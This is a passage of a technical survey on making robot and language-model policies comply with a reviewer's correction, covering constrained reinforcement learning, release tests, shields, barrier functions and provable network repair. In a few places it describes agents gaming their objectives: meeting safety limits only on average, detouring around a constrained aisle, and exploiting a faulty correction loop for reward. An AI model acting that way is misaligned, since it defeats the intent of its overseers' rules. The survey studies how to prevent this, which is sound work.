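The same problem occurs in language models. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2025) calls it "safety compensation". A model can be unsafe on some prompts and still meet a safety limit on average by being needlessly restrictive on others. An average over all prompts is a particularly poor measure for a reviewer who asked for a change in one kind of situation, because good behavior elsewhere can offset failures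 in that situation.

### Starting from a policy that breaks the rule

Two methods from 2026 try to make constrained training more dependable. In *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026) address the case where a corrected policy starts outside the limit. Their algorithm, FCPO, keeps CPO's trust region but replaces the strict cost condition with a penalty σ·max(0, J_C − d). Training can then start from any policy, and one formula covers both repairing violations and improving the reward. If σ is at least as large as the shadow price, the penalized problem has the same solution as the constrained one. They prove that violations never grow from one update to the next in an idealized version of the algorithm. The practical version has a loose bound of the same form as CPO's.

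Sun and colleagues tested FCPO on eight simulated tasks with a cost limit of 25. It met the limit in six, while CPO met it in four. In the other two tasks, where a robot had to reach goals among obstacles, FCPO's average costs were about 30 and 31. Its results barely changed when σ varied from 5 to 40, so engineers would not have to tune the penalty carefully. They also tested a Lagrangian method that damps the oscillation by adjusting λ to both the size and the trend of the violations. It met the limit in three tasks, but its cost still oscillated above and below the limit in the harder ones.

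Even when FCPO succeeds, it keeps only the average cost within the limit. In one task with a limit of 25, its mean cost was 13.7 with a standard deviation of 23.2. If every run's cost had been between 0 and 25, the standard deviation could have been about 13 at most, so some runs must have exceeded the limit.

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) adapts the Lagrangian method to large language and vision-language models. Developers often train these models with GRPO, which samples a group of answers to the same prompt and standardizes each answer's score by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If engineers add up the reward and costs before standardizing, the multipliers no longer reliably set how much each cost counts relative to the reward. For example, if the reward varies a hundred times as much within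 a group as the cost does, the cost has almost no influence on what the model learns, even when both have equal weight. Constrained GRPO standardizes the reward and each cost separately, then applies the multipliers.

In a small grid world, the agent had to reach a goal while keeping two rates below 1%: how often it stepped on lava and how often it ran its battery low. When the researchers combined the scores first, both rates fell almost to zero. With Constrained GRPO, they rose toward 1%. The researchers count this as a success because the agent was using the violations the limit allowed, but a reviewer who meant the 1% as a tolerance for accidents might disagree.

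In the more demanding driving experiment, Girgis and colleagues retrained a vision-language model with 3 billion weights under three constraints, each with a target of 99%. The "before" column below shows the model's results after it was trained to imitate recorded driving but before this retraining.

| Requirement | Before | After, real scenes | After, harder synthetic scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
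| No collision that is the car's fault | 95.3% | 95.7% | 85.3% |
| Stays on drivable ground | 78.9% | 92.8% | 83.0% |
| Drives in the right direction | 97.8% | 98.9% | 89.7% |

The largest problem shrank considerably, but the model still missed all three targets. It missed them by more in the synthetic scenes, which test whether a car can recover from a bad position. An older Lagrangian algorithm did better on collisions, scoring 98.6% in real scenes. Setting the whole reward to zero after any violation reduced the collision score to 89.7%, below its starting value, probably because a reward of zero doesn't indicate which change would help.

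### Turning interventions into a constraint

All these methods need someone to write the cost down. *BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) instead derives it from the way people correct a robot arm. A large pretrained model with frozen weights proposes each short stretch of motion, and a small second network, the residual policy, adjusts the proposals. When a person takes over, the system stores both the proposed motion and the human's correction.

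A correction model learns from these pairs to predict what a person would do instead and how much people's corrections vary in each dimension of the motion. The constraint takes the difference between the robot's action and the predicted correction in each dimension, divides it by the typical variation, squares the result and limits the average. Suppose people who take over in the aisle always brake to within about 0.05 metres per second of the same speed but steer anywhere within about half a metre. The constraint then restricts the robot's speed much more tightly than its sideways position. Driving 0.2 metres per second too fast contributes (0.2/0.05)² = 16, while driving 0.2 metres to one side contributes (0.2/0.5)² = 0.16.

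An additional network outputs a multiplier for each state, so the strength of the constraint varies by situation. The training objective also penalizes any departure from the frozen model's proposal.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on three tasks with real robots and one in simulation. Training on each task began with about 20 recorded episodes of corrections, followed by 70 practice episodes on the real tasks and 25 in simulation. The average success rate rose from 38.8% to 91.2%, while two other methods with the same amount of data reached 57.5% and 42.1%. Success on hanging a bag of snacks on a rack rose from 0% to 85%. Some cases still took a lot of human effort, such as a cloth-aligning task in which people controlled the robot for 65% of the training time.

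These figures measure whether the robot finished its task. The correction model and the multipliers operate only during training, so nothing checks the constraint once the robot is at work. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the predicted variation is less reliable where there are few corrections, and a reviewer who comments on one aisle provides few.

A reviewer who works from recordings could use the simpler method in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025). People label recorded trajectories as safe or unsafe, and the algorithm turns the labels into a constraint that it enforces with a Lagrange multiplier, without any new runs. Nobody has to write a formula, but the algorithm has to infer from the labels what made a trajectory unsafe. For a rule as simple as the aisle's, writing the formula directly avoids errors in that inference.

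### Releasing a policy only if it passes a test

Since training cannot promise compliance, engineers can add a test between training and release. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, call algorithms with such a promise *Seldonian*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The user supplies a measure g of undesirable behavior, which is zero or less when a policy is acceptable, and a tolerated failure probability δ. (This δ has nothing to do with the size of CPO's trust region.) The algorithm a, applied to data D, must satisfy

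Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Their algorithms use one part of the data to find a promising candidate and the rest to test it. If the test gives enough confidence that g is at most zero, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "no solution found", and the old policy stays in place.

Suppose the aisle rule tolerates some speeding in at most 5% of crossings, and δ is also 5%. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard tool for such tests, bounds the true rate at √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) above the rate observed in n independent crossings. With this bound, a robot that never speeds during the test needs 600 crossings to pass. With a test designed for yes-or-no outcomes, it needs only 59, by the same reasoning as for the 300 clean crossings earlier.

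The probability in the formula reflects only the randomness of the data. If engineers repeated the whole procedure many times with fresh data, at most 5% of the attempts would release a policy that breaks the rule. This doesn't mean that the robot will avoid speeding in 95% of crossings. How often it may speed depends on g, which usually limits an average or a rate, so an approved robot may still speed occasionally. The proof also assumes that the test crossings resemble future ones. Some versions rely on assumptions that are only approximately true, such as normally distributed averages, and Thomas and colleagues call those versions *quasi-Seldonian*.

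The guarantee weakens further with each round of retraining. An earlier version of the method could release several improved policies in succession, and its paper originally gave 2δ as the upper bound on the chance of at least one bad release, regardless of the number of releases. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this bound to kδ for k rounds. With δ = 5%, it reaches 100% after 20 rounds.

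In the main experiment, a program learned to set insulin doses for a simulated patient with diabetes, under the constraint that a new policy must not cause more low blood sugar than the old one. An ordinary algorithm often proposed policies that broke this constraint, even though its reward penalized low blood sugar. The Seldonian version never broke it in 200 trials, and it found safe improvements after one to five months of data.

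Requiring a new policy to be no worse than the old one suits medicine better than it suits the aisle, where the old policy speeds every time and a new one could pass while doing the same. The engineers would have to set g to an absolute limit, and they would also need new data. The insulin program judged new policies by reweighting records of the old one, which works only for actions the old policy sometimes took. If the robot always crossed at 2 metres per second, there are no records of it crossing at 0.5, so the candidate policy has to make its test crossings in a simulator or under supervision.

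*High-Confidence Policy Improvement from Human Feedback* (Tse, Thomas and Niekum, 2025) extends the idea to cases where nobody can write the reward down. Its algorithm, POSTPI, learns from people's choices between pairs of trajectories. The probability that it returns a policy that performs worse than the initial one, by the standard behind those choices, is at most δ. This guarantee covers overall performance, so a robot could satisfy it by delivering faster elsewhere while still speeding in the aisle.

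### What happens outside the aisle

None of the constraints so far requires the robot to behave as before in the rest of the warehouse. The cost is zero there, and the reward depends only on totals. Crossing the aisle now takes 40 seconds, so any quicker detour earns more reward. A well-trained robot will take the detour, and the neighbouring aisle will fill with traffic that nobody asked for. Behaviour can also change without any gain in reward, because retraining under a constraint, or fine-tuning on a few corrected trajectories, adjusts weights that the policy uses everywhere.

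CPO's trust region doesn't prevent this, because it limits each update relative to the policy just before it, and hundreds of small steps can lead far from the original policy.

A penalty on divergence from a fixed copy of the old policy adds some protection. GRPO normally subtracts such a penalty from its training objective, equal to the KL divergence from that copy times a weight β that engineers choose. Changes that bring no benefit then lower the objective, so training tends to avoid them. For the aisle, however, an ordinary divergence penalty has two defects.

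The KL penalty also works directly against the change that the reviewer wants. If the old policy drove slowly in the aisle with a probability of 1% and the new one does so with 99%, the KL divergence at each such step is about 4.5. It is even larger if the old policy almost never drove slowly. Engineers can avoid this by applying the penalty only to states outside both the scope and the approach to it, where the robot has to brake.

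The penalty is also an average, so it has the same weakness as a limit on average speeding. Suppose the robot backs away from spilled liquid, which it meets once in 100,000 steps. If retraining reversed that behavior as completely as it changed the speed in the aisle, the average divergence would rise by only 0.000045. The penalty therefore protects rare responses the least, including emergency ones.

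Freezing most of the system gives firmer protection. In the phone-charging task, Zhao and colleagues let training adjust only the robot's right-arm joints, and only during the final, delicate phase. The frozen model alone controlled the left arm. For the warehouse robot, engineers could train a small add-on that acts only in the aisle and on the approach to it, so that the original network still chooses every action elsewhere.

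Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, aim to preserve the existing reward. They add a learned correction to it and push that correction toward zero wherever the reward already agrees with people's preferences. Where the two disagree, the method tends to lower the score of the behavior people disliked rather than raise the score of the alternative. This keeps the repair small and readable, but the robot's behavior can still change outside the aisle, even though the reward there is the same. The robot plans its whole route, so a penalty in one aisle can lead it to take another.

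## Can the constraint be enforced while the agent runs?

A retrained policy can still speed on a particular crossing. A shield prevents this by replacing each command that is too fast before it reaches the motors. Shields also make rules easier to change, because engineers can swap a rule without changing the policy. As *Follow the STARs* (2025) points out, methods that build a rule into the policy have to produce a new policy whenever the rule changes.

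In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues compute a shield from the rule and a coarse model of the world. They assume very little about the policy, which can be a neural network that nobody understands. This gives the strongest of the four kinds of assurance, which is compliance at every step as long as the stated model holds.

### From a rule to a game

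The rule has to be in *temporal logic*, a notation for statements about sequences of events. Its operator G means "at every step from now on", so the aisle rule is

G(in the aisle → speed ≤ 0.5)

Shields normally enforce *safety specifications*, which are rules where any violation happens at a definite moment and cannot be undone. Examples are a speed limit and "once the valve opens, it stays open for three seconds", although checking the valve rule requires some memory of recent steps. "The robot eventually delivers its bin" is not a safety specification, because the robot always has more time to deliver it. A robot that parks outside the aisle forever satisfies the speed limit, so the reward has to encourage it to keep driving.

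Next, an engineer writes the model. For the aisle, the model has to include the robot's distance from the border, speed and braking strength, but not the bin's contents or destination. The model can be crude as long as anything that can happen in the warehouse can also happen in the model.

The rule and the model together define a *safety game* between the robot and its environment. The robot picks an action, and the environment then picks the outcome from those the model allows, such as how well the tyres grip. The robot loses if it ever breaks the rule. Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe how to solve the game by working backward:

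1. Start with the set of all states that break the rule.
2. Add every state in which, whatever the robot does, the environment has a reply that leads into the set.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing new.

The final set is the losing set, and computing it takes time proportional to the size of the model. The shield then permits only actions that cannot lead into the losing set. A robot outside the set always has such an action, since otherwise step 2 would have added its current state. So a robot that starts outside the losing set never breaks the rule, provided the model is right.

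### Where the robot has to brake

Suppose the robot brakes at 1 metre per second squared and each turn of the game lasts half a second, so a turn of full braking slows the robot by 0.5 metres per second. The robot covers 0.875 metres while slowing from 2 to 1.5 metres per second, another 0.625 while slowing to 1, and another 0.375 while slowing to 0.5. For a robot at 2 metres per second, the first round of step 2 therefore adds the last 0.875 metres before the aisle. The second round extends this to 1.5 metres and the third to 1.875. The fourth adds nothing, because the robot has slowed to the limit by then. The 1.875 metres matches the braking distance worked out earlier.

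A simpler check would simulate one step ahead and block any command that breaks the rule in that step. If the robot gets a new command every 0.1 seconds, it travels 0.2 metres per step, so the check first intervenes when the robot is at most 0.2 metres from the aisle. Even with full braking from there, the robot enters the aisle at √(2² − 2 × 1 × 0.2) ≈ 1.9 metres per second and stays over the speed limit for another 1.675 metres. Alshiekh and colleagues make the same point with a car that is heading for a cliff and has to slow down long before anything looks wrong.

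The shield only needs to look one step ahead if it checks against the losing set instead of the rule itself. It checks whether the robot could still slow down in time after one more step at full speed. With steps of 0.2 metres, the robot begins to brake between 1.875 and 2.075 metres from the aisle. A correct shield must therefore change the robot's behavior on a strip of corridor that the reviewer never marked. The robot loses little time here, since braking over 1.875 metres takes 1.5 seconds, compared with 0.94 seconds to cover the same distance at full speed.

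The strip grows if the model must allow for worse conditions. On a floor where the brakes work half as well, the robot needs 3.75 metres to stop. If the environment can choose that floor in the game, the shield starts braking 3.75 metres out on dry days too. If someone switches the rule on while a robot is 1 metre from the aisle at full speed, the robot is already in the losing set, so the fleet software should activate new rules between jobs.

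### Masking actions or replacing them

A shield can act before or after the policy chooses an action. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, call the first arrangement a *pre-shield*, which gives the policy a list of permitted actions to choose from. A *post-shield* lets the policy choose freely and replaces the choice only if it is unsafe.

Masking leaves more of the decision to the policy, but the learning algorithm has to accept a list of forbidden actions. Replacement works with any policy, including one that is already trained, as it usually is after a reviewer's correction. But someone has to choose the substitute, which could be a fixed action such as braking, the least risky action, or the permitted action that the policy rates highest. In the aisle, the shield should reduce the speed and leave the steering unchanged, because a full stop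 would satisfy the rule but leave the bin undelivered.

Replacing actions during training can also distort learning. If the policy chooses "accelerate", the shield brakes, and the algorithm credits the resulting reward to "accelerate", the policy wrongly associates accelerating with the result of braking. Koenighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the reward to the action the shield carried out.

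If engineers add a post-shield to a finished policy without retraining, the shield passes commands through unchanged outside the aisle and its approach, so the same state still produces the same action there. But the policy now crosses the aisle at 0.5 metres per second, a speed it may never have driven there, so its steering could be worse. Retraining with the shield in place would fix the steering, but it would also let the robot learn to detour through the neighbouring aisle.

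### Accepting some risk

Sometimes no behavior is completely safe. Suppose one approach in 200 is slippery enough to double the braking distance. The absolute shield brakes 3.75 metres out every time because of this rare case. A *probabilistic shield* instead computes the risk of each action a in state s:

risk(s, a) = the probability of breaking the rule within the next h steps if the agent takes a and then acts as safely as possible

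It permits actions with a risk of at most δ. With δ = 1%, the robot may keep its speed until about 1.875 metres from the aisle, since only 0.5% of approaches then go wrong. The limit of h steps is necessary because, over unlimited time, even a very rare failure becomes almost certain. Engineers can set h to the length of a job or a battery charge.

The threshold can also be too strict. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) trained agents for a two-player version of Snake, in which each snake must eat its own apples and avoid collisions. A shield with a 1% threshold kept its snake away from apples that carried any appreciable risk, which gave the opponent time to finish first. But *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) reports that shielded learning led to fewer violations and better performance than unshielded learning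 in Pac-Man and in a warehouse with service robots.

If every available action exceeds the risk threshold, Pranger and Könighofer's shield allows only the least risky ones. This keeps the robot moving, but the probability limit no longer holds from that point.

A limit on the risk of each step may also fail to limit the risk of a whole run. Koenighofer and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that must keep its chance of failure over four steps to at most 10%, which allows it to use a risky action B only once. The shield permits B if the agent could still meet the limit by acting safely afterward. At the next step, it repeats this calculation without counting the risk already taken, and permits B again. If each use carries a 10% risk, an agent that uses B four times has a 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34% chance of failing.

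In a game comparable to the Snake experiment, a shield that looked ten steps ahead took about six hours to compute. Könighofer and colleagues avoid this delay by calculating the risks of the next decision while the agent is still carrying out the last one, and in Snake they could look 17 steps ahead in under a second. A warehouse robot has time for such calculations while it drives down a long corridor to the next junction, but not between two motor commands. Pranger and Könighofer provide a software library that reduces the programming to a few lines, but the user must still supply the model, and the library handles only small models.

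### Continuous speeds and positions

Position and speed vary continuously, so control engineers often work with equations of motion instead of turns. The state changes at a rate f(x, u, w), where x is the state, u the command and w a disturbance such as wheel slip. Two methods then replace the safety game.

*Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* starts from a margin l(x) that is zero or more exactly when the state complies. For the aisle, this is the formula from earlier, max(d, 0.5 − v), where d is the distance to the border and v the speed. The method computes a value V(x), the lowest margin that will ever occur from x onward if the robot acts as well as possible and the disturbances are as bad as possible. The losing set consists of the states where V is negative. As long as V is above zero, the policy can do what it likes. Where V reaches zero, the command must keep it from falling:

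∇V(x) · f(x, u, w) ≥ 0 for every disturbance w that the model allows

This gives the exact losing set, up to numerical error, but standard solvers compute V on a grid. With 100 points per variable, a grid over distance and speed has 10,000 points, and a grid over six variables has a trillion.

A *control barrier function* avoids the grid if an engineer can write down a suitable function h(x) that is negative throughout the losing set. The filter requires, at every moment,

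dh/dt ≥ −α·h(x)

for some α > 0. So h may fall, but ever more slowly as it approaches zero, and it never becomes negative. Among the commands that meet this condition, the filter picks the one closest to the policy's own.

For a robot driving toward the aisle faster than 0.5 metres per second, a natural choice is the distance it has to spare, h = d − (v² − 0.25)/2. An acceleration u changes h at the rate −v(1 + u), so the condition becomes

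u ≤ αh/v − 1

At a speed of 2 metres per second with α = 1 per second, a robot with 2 metres to spare may hold its speed but not accelerate. With 1 metre to spare it must brake at 0.5 metres per second squared, and with nothing to spare it must brake fully. It begins to slow down 3.875 metres from the aisle instead of 1.875. With α = 10, the filter takes effect only in the last 0.2 metres before full braking becomes unavoidable. A smaller α makes the ride smoother but preserves less of the old behavior. For any α, the proof requires that some available command always meets the condition, and it fails if h assumes stronger brakes than the robot has.

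*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) needs neither the grid nor the formula for h. At each step, the algorithm simulates the policy's command followed by a backup policy, such as braking to a stop. If the simulated backup brings the robot safely to rest within a fixed number of steps, the robot carries out the command. Otherwise it follows the backup until the test succeeds again. The core of the safety proof is that the robot starts at rest and every command it accepts leaves it a tested way to stop. The worse the backup is at stopping the robot safely, the more of the policy's commands the method rejects. The method also requires accurate perception and known, deterministic dynamics, so in its basic form it does not cover the slippery floor.

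### Corrections from people who can't program

Nobody in these studies asked an ordinary reviewer for the rule. van Waveren and colleagues did so with their kitchen robot, in an early direct test of turning lay people's corrections into shields. The robot learned a task in one kitchen and failed in another, and 28 people recruited online saw a picture of the failure and a list of the actions leading up to it. The corrections were of three types:

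- *Refine an action.* Chop a whole tomato when the slices run out, as described earlier.
- *Use another item.* There is no wheat flour, so use almond flour.
- *Forbid an action.* The robot gets stuck on carpet, so it must never move onto a carpeted tile.

On average, 67% of the answers contained a rule that worked. Even people whose written answers were correct struggled to express them in a visual programming tool.

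The researchers then retrained the robot behind shields built from correct answers. In the salad task with the missing tomato slices, it converged 30% faster on average than without a shield. In the cake task it needed 104 episodes, while the unshielded robot had not reliably learned the task after 500. In the carpet task, a hand-written penalty for stepping on the carpet also worked, but training took 25% more episodes than with the shield and was less stable.

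For each task, the team also tried one wrong answer. In the salad task, the endless loop over the missing tomato slice counted as a single step and ended the episode, so the robot learned that triggering the bad correction lost less reward than looking for a way to make the salad. The wrong answer in the cake task caused a similar loop. The one in the carpet task was harder to spot because it told the robot to move one tile down, one right and one up, which happened to lead to the goal in that kitchen. With this answer, the robot learned fastest of all and earned a higher reward than with the correct one, but in a larger kitchen the same moves might take it away from its goal. Counting how many times in a row a shield intervenes would expose the loops, but catching the carpet rule requires testing it in other kitchens.

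These shields are also weaker than those of Alshiekh and colleagues because they check only whether the next action leads directly to an undesired state and do not compute a losing set. That is enough for a robot that moves one tile at a time and can always stop at the edge of the carpet. With the aisle rule, the agent would brake too late, as it does with the one-step check.

### Learning what to block

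A reviewer may find it easier to veto bad actions than to state a rule. In *Trial without Error* (2017), a person watches an agent play video games and blocks catastrophic actions, and a classifier called the Blocker learns to imitate these decisions. In Pong, the Blocker replaces every blocked action with "up". In Space Invaders, it keeps the agent's chosen move and removes only the firing, much as an aisle shield should change the speed and leave the steering alone. A classifier can misjudge a situation it has not seen, so a learned Blocker does not guarantee anything by itself.

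*Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022) aims for a more modest guarantee, that the agent never repeats a mistake. Its shield is a table of state–action pairs that have led to catastrophe. Agents can share the table, so when one makes a mistake, the others avoid it too. In a small grid world with hidden lava, ten agents with a shared table learned the best policy about ten times faster than ten agents with separate tables.

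It can be hard to tell which action belongs in the table. If the robot enters the aisle too fast, its last command before the border may well have been full braking. The mistake was the earlier command that took the robot into the losing set. Shperberg and colleagues assume that the agent receives a label identifying that earlier command, perhaps from a simulator run backward or from an expert who investigates the incident.

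In the aisle example, a table of known mistakes would be a poor substitute for the reviewer's one-sentence rule, which covers all the cases below. The robot never returns to exactly the same distance and speed, so no entry in an exact table would ever match. If engineers rounded the values to a grid, the robots would still have to make a mistake in each cell before the table covered it. A classifier trained on the table could generalize to nearby cells, but it could also block safe actions or permit a known mistake again.

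### What happens when the shield comes off

A policy trained behind a shield may not learn the rule that the shield enforces, so it may still need the shield after training. Könighofer and colleagues tested this with their Snake agents by pausing training at regular intervals and letting the current policy play 1,000 games without a shield. Policies trained behind an ordinary shield caused more collisions in these games than policies trained without one, probably because an agent that never carries out a forbidden action is never punished for it and so doesn't learn to avoid it.

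The team therefore tried *informed* shields, which penalized the agent 100 points for every action they blocked. For an agent rewarded mainly for eating apples, the penalties considerably reduced collisions if the shield was strict, but not if it was lenient. The table shows the final results for a second agent, whose rewards encouraged it to cut off its opponent.

| Training | Wins in 1,000 games without a shield | Wins in 1,000 games with a shield |
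|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Ordinary shield | 698 | 906 |
| Informed shield, strict | 776 | 919 |
| Informed shield, lenient | 741 | 925 |

This agent improved when told which actions the shield had blocked, but without a shield it still did worse than the agent that had learned from its collisions. With a shield during play, all four versions performed about equally well and none lost through a collision.

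*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) reports a more encouraging result from six grid-world tasks where the agent sees only part of its surroundings. After learning, agents that never had a shield violated the rule 1,023 times in 5,000 episodes. Agents whose shield was switched off suddenly during training violated it 502 times, and those whose shield was phased out, by applying it with a steadily falling probability, violated it 5 times. Agents that kept the shield never violated the rule.

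After the shield was removed, the Snake policies had to play without it and without further training, while Carr and colleagues' agents kept training and could learn from their own violations. Those agents committed 27 violations when the shield was removed gradually and 1,867 when it was removed suddenly. For the aisle, it is safest to assume that a policy retrained behind a shield needs the shield permanently. If another warehouse copies the network without the shield, the robots there may drive worse than the original ones did. A shield added without retraining doesn't carry this risk, because removing it restores the old behavior.

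### If the model is wrong

The most serious objection to shields is that the proof of safety applies to a model, which may not match the real warehouse. Carr and colleagues show that for absolute shields, the model must contain every transition that can really happen, but the probabilities may be wrong or missing. Extra transitions only make the shield more cautious. Carr and colleagues also handle uncertain observations cautiously, by tracking all the states the agent might be in and permitting only actions that are safe in every one of them. If the warehouse robot's position could be off by 0.3 metres, the shield would treat the robot as 0.3 metres closer to the aisle than measured.

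Probabilistic shields also depend on the estimated probabilities. Suppose full braking worked in all 100 test runs. A shield that uses the observed failure rate sets the risk of brake failure to zero and lets the robot brake at the last moment. But a 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate extends up to 3.6%.

In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues build the shield from the intervals instead of the observed rates. In their version of the game, the opponent may choose any probabilities within the intervals. The shield also keeps a *violation budget*, the probability of failure still allowed for the rest of the run. It permits a choice only if the budget needed afterward, averaged over outcomes under the worst-case probabilities, does not exceed the current budget. Risks taken at different steps therefore count against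 one total, so the agent can't exceed the limit by repeating action B.

Two theorems about the shield hold with a chosen confidence, such as 95%. First, any policy that obeys the shield keeps the chance of a violation in the real environment below the chosen limit. Second, under further conditions on the model, the shield permits a policy that earns nearly as much reward as the best safe one, and the gap shrinks as the amount of data grows. This rules out a shield that is safe only because it forbids almost everything.

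In tests on media streaming, a grid world and Pac-Man, the robust shields met the required safety level but earned less reward when there were few samples. In one version of Pac-Man, small samples gave intervals so wide that no shield could meet the limit. Shields built from observed rates often earned more reward, but with small and medium samples they frequently missed the safety level. With enough data, up to 20,000 samples for each action in each state, the robust shields came close to one built from the true probabilities.

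In braking tests, for example, bringing the upper end of the 95% interval for the failure rate down to 1% takes 368 runs without a failure, for just one speed on one kind of floor. The method needs all its intervals to be right at once, so each has to be wider, and narrowing them takes still more data. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues draw their samples from a simulator, which makes it practical to collect this many. But the intervals account only for sampling error. If the simulated floor has more grip than the real one, more samples will narrow the intervals without correcting the shield's underestimate of the braking distance.

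## Can a controller be edited so that only the faulty region changes?

A shield leaves the faulty policy in place and corrects its actions as the robot drives. For small networks, engineers can also change the policy itself and prove what the change does, which researchers call *provable repair*. They specify the required outputs and solve for a change that produces them.

Most of these methods apply to networks of *rectified linear units*, or ReLUs. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. A unit is on when its sum is positive and off when it is not. All inputs that produce the same on–off pattern across the network form a *linear region*, within which the network reduces to a single linear formula, such as 3x₁ + x₂ − 1.

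### Solving for the smallest change in the weights

*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) illustrates its method with a network that has one input, x. The network outputs −x when x is between 0 and 1, and −1 when x is between 1 and 2. The repaired network must output a value between −1 and −0.8 at x = 0.5, and between −0.2 and 0 at x = 1.5.

Changing only the faulty region is hard in an ordinary network because each weight affects both the slope of the output within a region and where the region ends. Changing a weight can therefore move an input into another region, where the output follows a different formula.

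Sotoudeh and Thakur separate the two jobs by keeping two copies of the network. One copy has frozen weights and only determines which units are on. The other computes the output with that on–off pattern, and its weights may change. The output then varies linearly with the weights of any one layer in the second copy. In the example, let Δ₂ and Δ₃ be the changes to the weights leading into the second and third units, and Δ₄ the change to the third unit's constant term. The requirements become

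−1 ≤ −0.5 − 0.5Δ₂ ≤ −0.8

−0.2 ≤ −1 − 1.5Δ₂ + 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄ ≤ 0

This is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently. The total change is smallest when Δ₂ = 0.6, Δ₃ ≈ 1.13 and Δ₄ = 0, which puts the two outputs at exactly −0.8 and −0.2.

For a chosen layer, the method either returns the smallest change that meets every requirement or proves that no change to that layer's second copy can meet them. It can also repair infinitely many inputs at once, because the output is linear on each region and checking the region's corners is therefore enough. But the software that finds the corners handles only lines and planes of inputs, so engineers could cover every combination of distance and speed for the warehouse robot only if its load and heading were fixed.

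The proof does not cover any other inputs. In the example, the requirements cover only two inputs, but the repair changes the output for every x above 0. At x = 2, the output rises from −1 to about 0.07. The repaired output also jumps from −1.6 to about −0.47 at x = 1, where the frozen copy switches the third unit on and the altered formulas no longer meet. If x were a distance and the output an acceleration, the robot would lurch at x = 1.

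A small change to a network's weights often changes its behavior only slightly, but this isn't guaranteed. Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired a network that advises pilots how to avoid a collision. The repaired network still gave correct advice at all 5,466 test points where the original had, while fine-tuning made the advice wrong at 650 of them. The repair also corrected the advice at 5,176 of 5,466 faulty points that it had not been given. But when Fu and Li (2021) applied the same method to a simplified version of such a network in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, the repair made the advice wrong in up to 8% of the regions where the advice had been correct.

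Majd, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair*, reject the two-copy design for robot control because of the jumps. Their method, NNRepLayer, keeps a single network and uses a solver to choose new weights for one layer, together with the on–off state of each affected unit for each sample input. The solution must meet the safety limits on every sample, and the solver looks for one that still fits the original training data and changes no weight by much. This is much slower and took up to 10 hours for layers of 256 units.

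The guarantee covers only the samples supplied, which numbered 150 in the tests on a powered ankle prosthesis. One test used a conditional rule, like the one for the aisle, that the ankle must stay out of one range of angles whenever the thigh is within another. On average, the repair fixed 93% of the violating samples and broke 0.11% of the compliant test samples. Fine-tuning fixed 72% and broke 0.27%.

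*Certifiably-correct Control Policies for Safe Learning and Adaptation in Assistive Robotics* (Majd, Clark and colleagues, 2023) extends the guarantee beyond the samples by adding a verifier that searches for inputs that still break the rule and returns them as new samples. If this loop ends, the rule holds for every input in the chosen set, but the loop may never end.

### A patch that is active only near the fault

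Fu and Li's method, REASSURE, keeps the original weights unchanged and adds a small network that outputs a correction inside the faulty linear region and zero farther away. In their example, the original network has two inputs between 0 and 1, and its output must stay between 0 and 2. In one region the output is 3x₁ + x₂ − 1, which reaches 3 when both inputs are 1. Adding the correction p(x) = −½x₁ − ½x₂ lowers the output there to 2.

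To confine the correction, the patch contains a *support network* g, which equals 1 throughout the region and falls to 0 a short distance outside it. The patch outputs

h(x) = ReLU(p(x) + K·g(x) − K) − ReLU(−p(x) + K·g(x) − K)

where K is at least as large as p ever gets, ignoring its sign. Inside the region g is 1, so the K terms cancel and h equals p. Where g is 0, neither bracket is positive and h is 0. In between, the correction fades out, so the output has no jumps.

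Fu and Li prove that the patched network meets the requirement throughout the region and that their method always finds a patch. If the fade is steep enough, regions that do not touch the repaired one keep their old outputs exactly. Outputs in adjoining regions may change slightly, but any region that met the requirement before still does. No other repair that is linear on the region has a smaller maximum change.

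In the collision-avoidance test, the patches repaired 87 faulty regions and broke none of the 79 correct regions checked. The network's accuracy, originally 97.9%, stayed between 97.8% and 98.1%. With Sotoudeh and Thakur's method, it fell to between 83% and 90%. Each patch added 66 parameters on average, so repairing all 87 regions would add about 5,700 parameters to a network that has about 3,000.

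Training, not the reviewer, determines the edges of a linear region. In the two-input example, the output at (0.6, 0.4) was an acceptable 1.2, but the patch lowers it to 0.7 because the point is in the same region as the fault. If a region straddled the aisle's border, the correction would also apply in the corridor unless engineers first split the region along that border.

The patches also did badly in one prosthesis test, where the rule limited how far the ankle angle could change from one step to the next. Majd and colleagues report that REASSURE fixed 19% of the violating samples and caused violations in 85% of the compliant ones, possibly because Fu and Li's theorems assume a fixed set of permitted outputs, whereas this limit changes with the previous command.

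For large networks, the patch can start at an intermediate layer, which makes the calculation manageable. The change is then confined to a region of the network's internal features rather than a region of its inputs, so it can affect situations that look quite different to a person from the faulty ones.

### Protecting what already works

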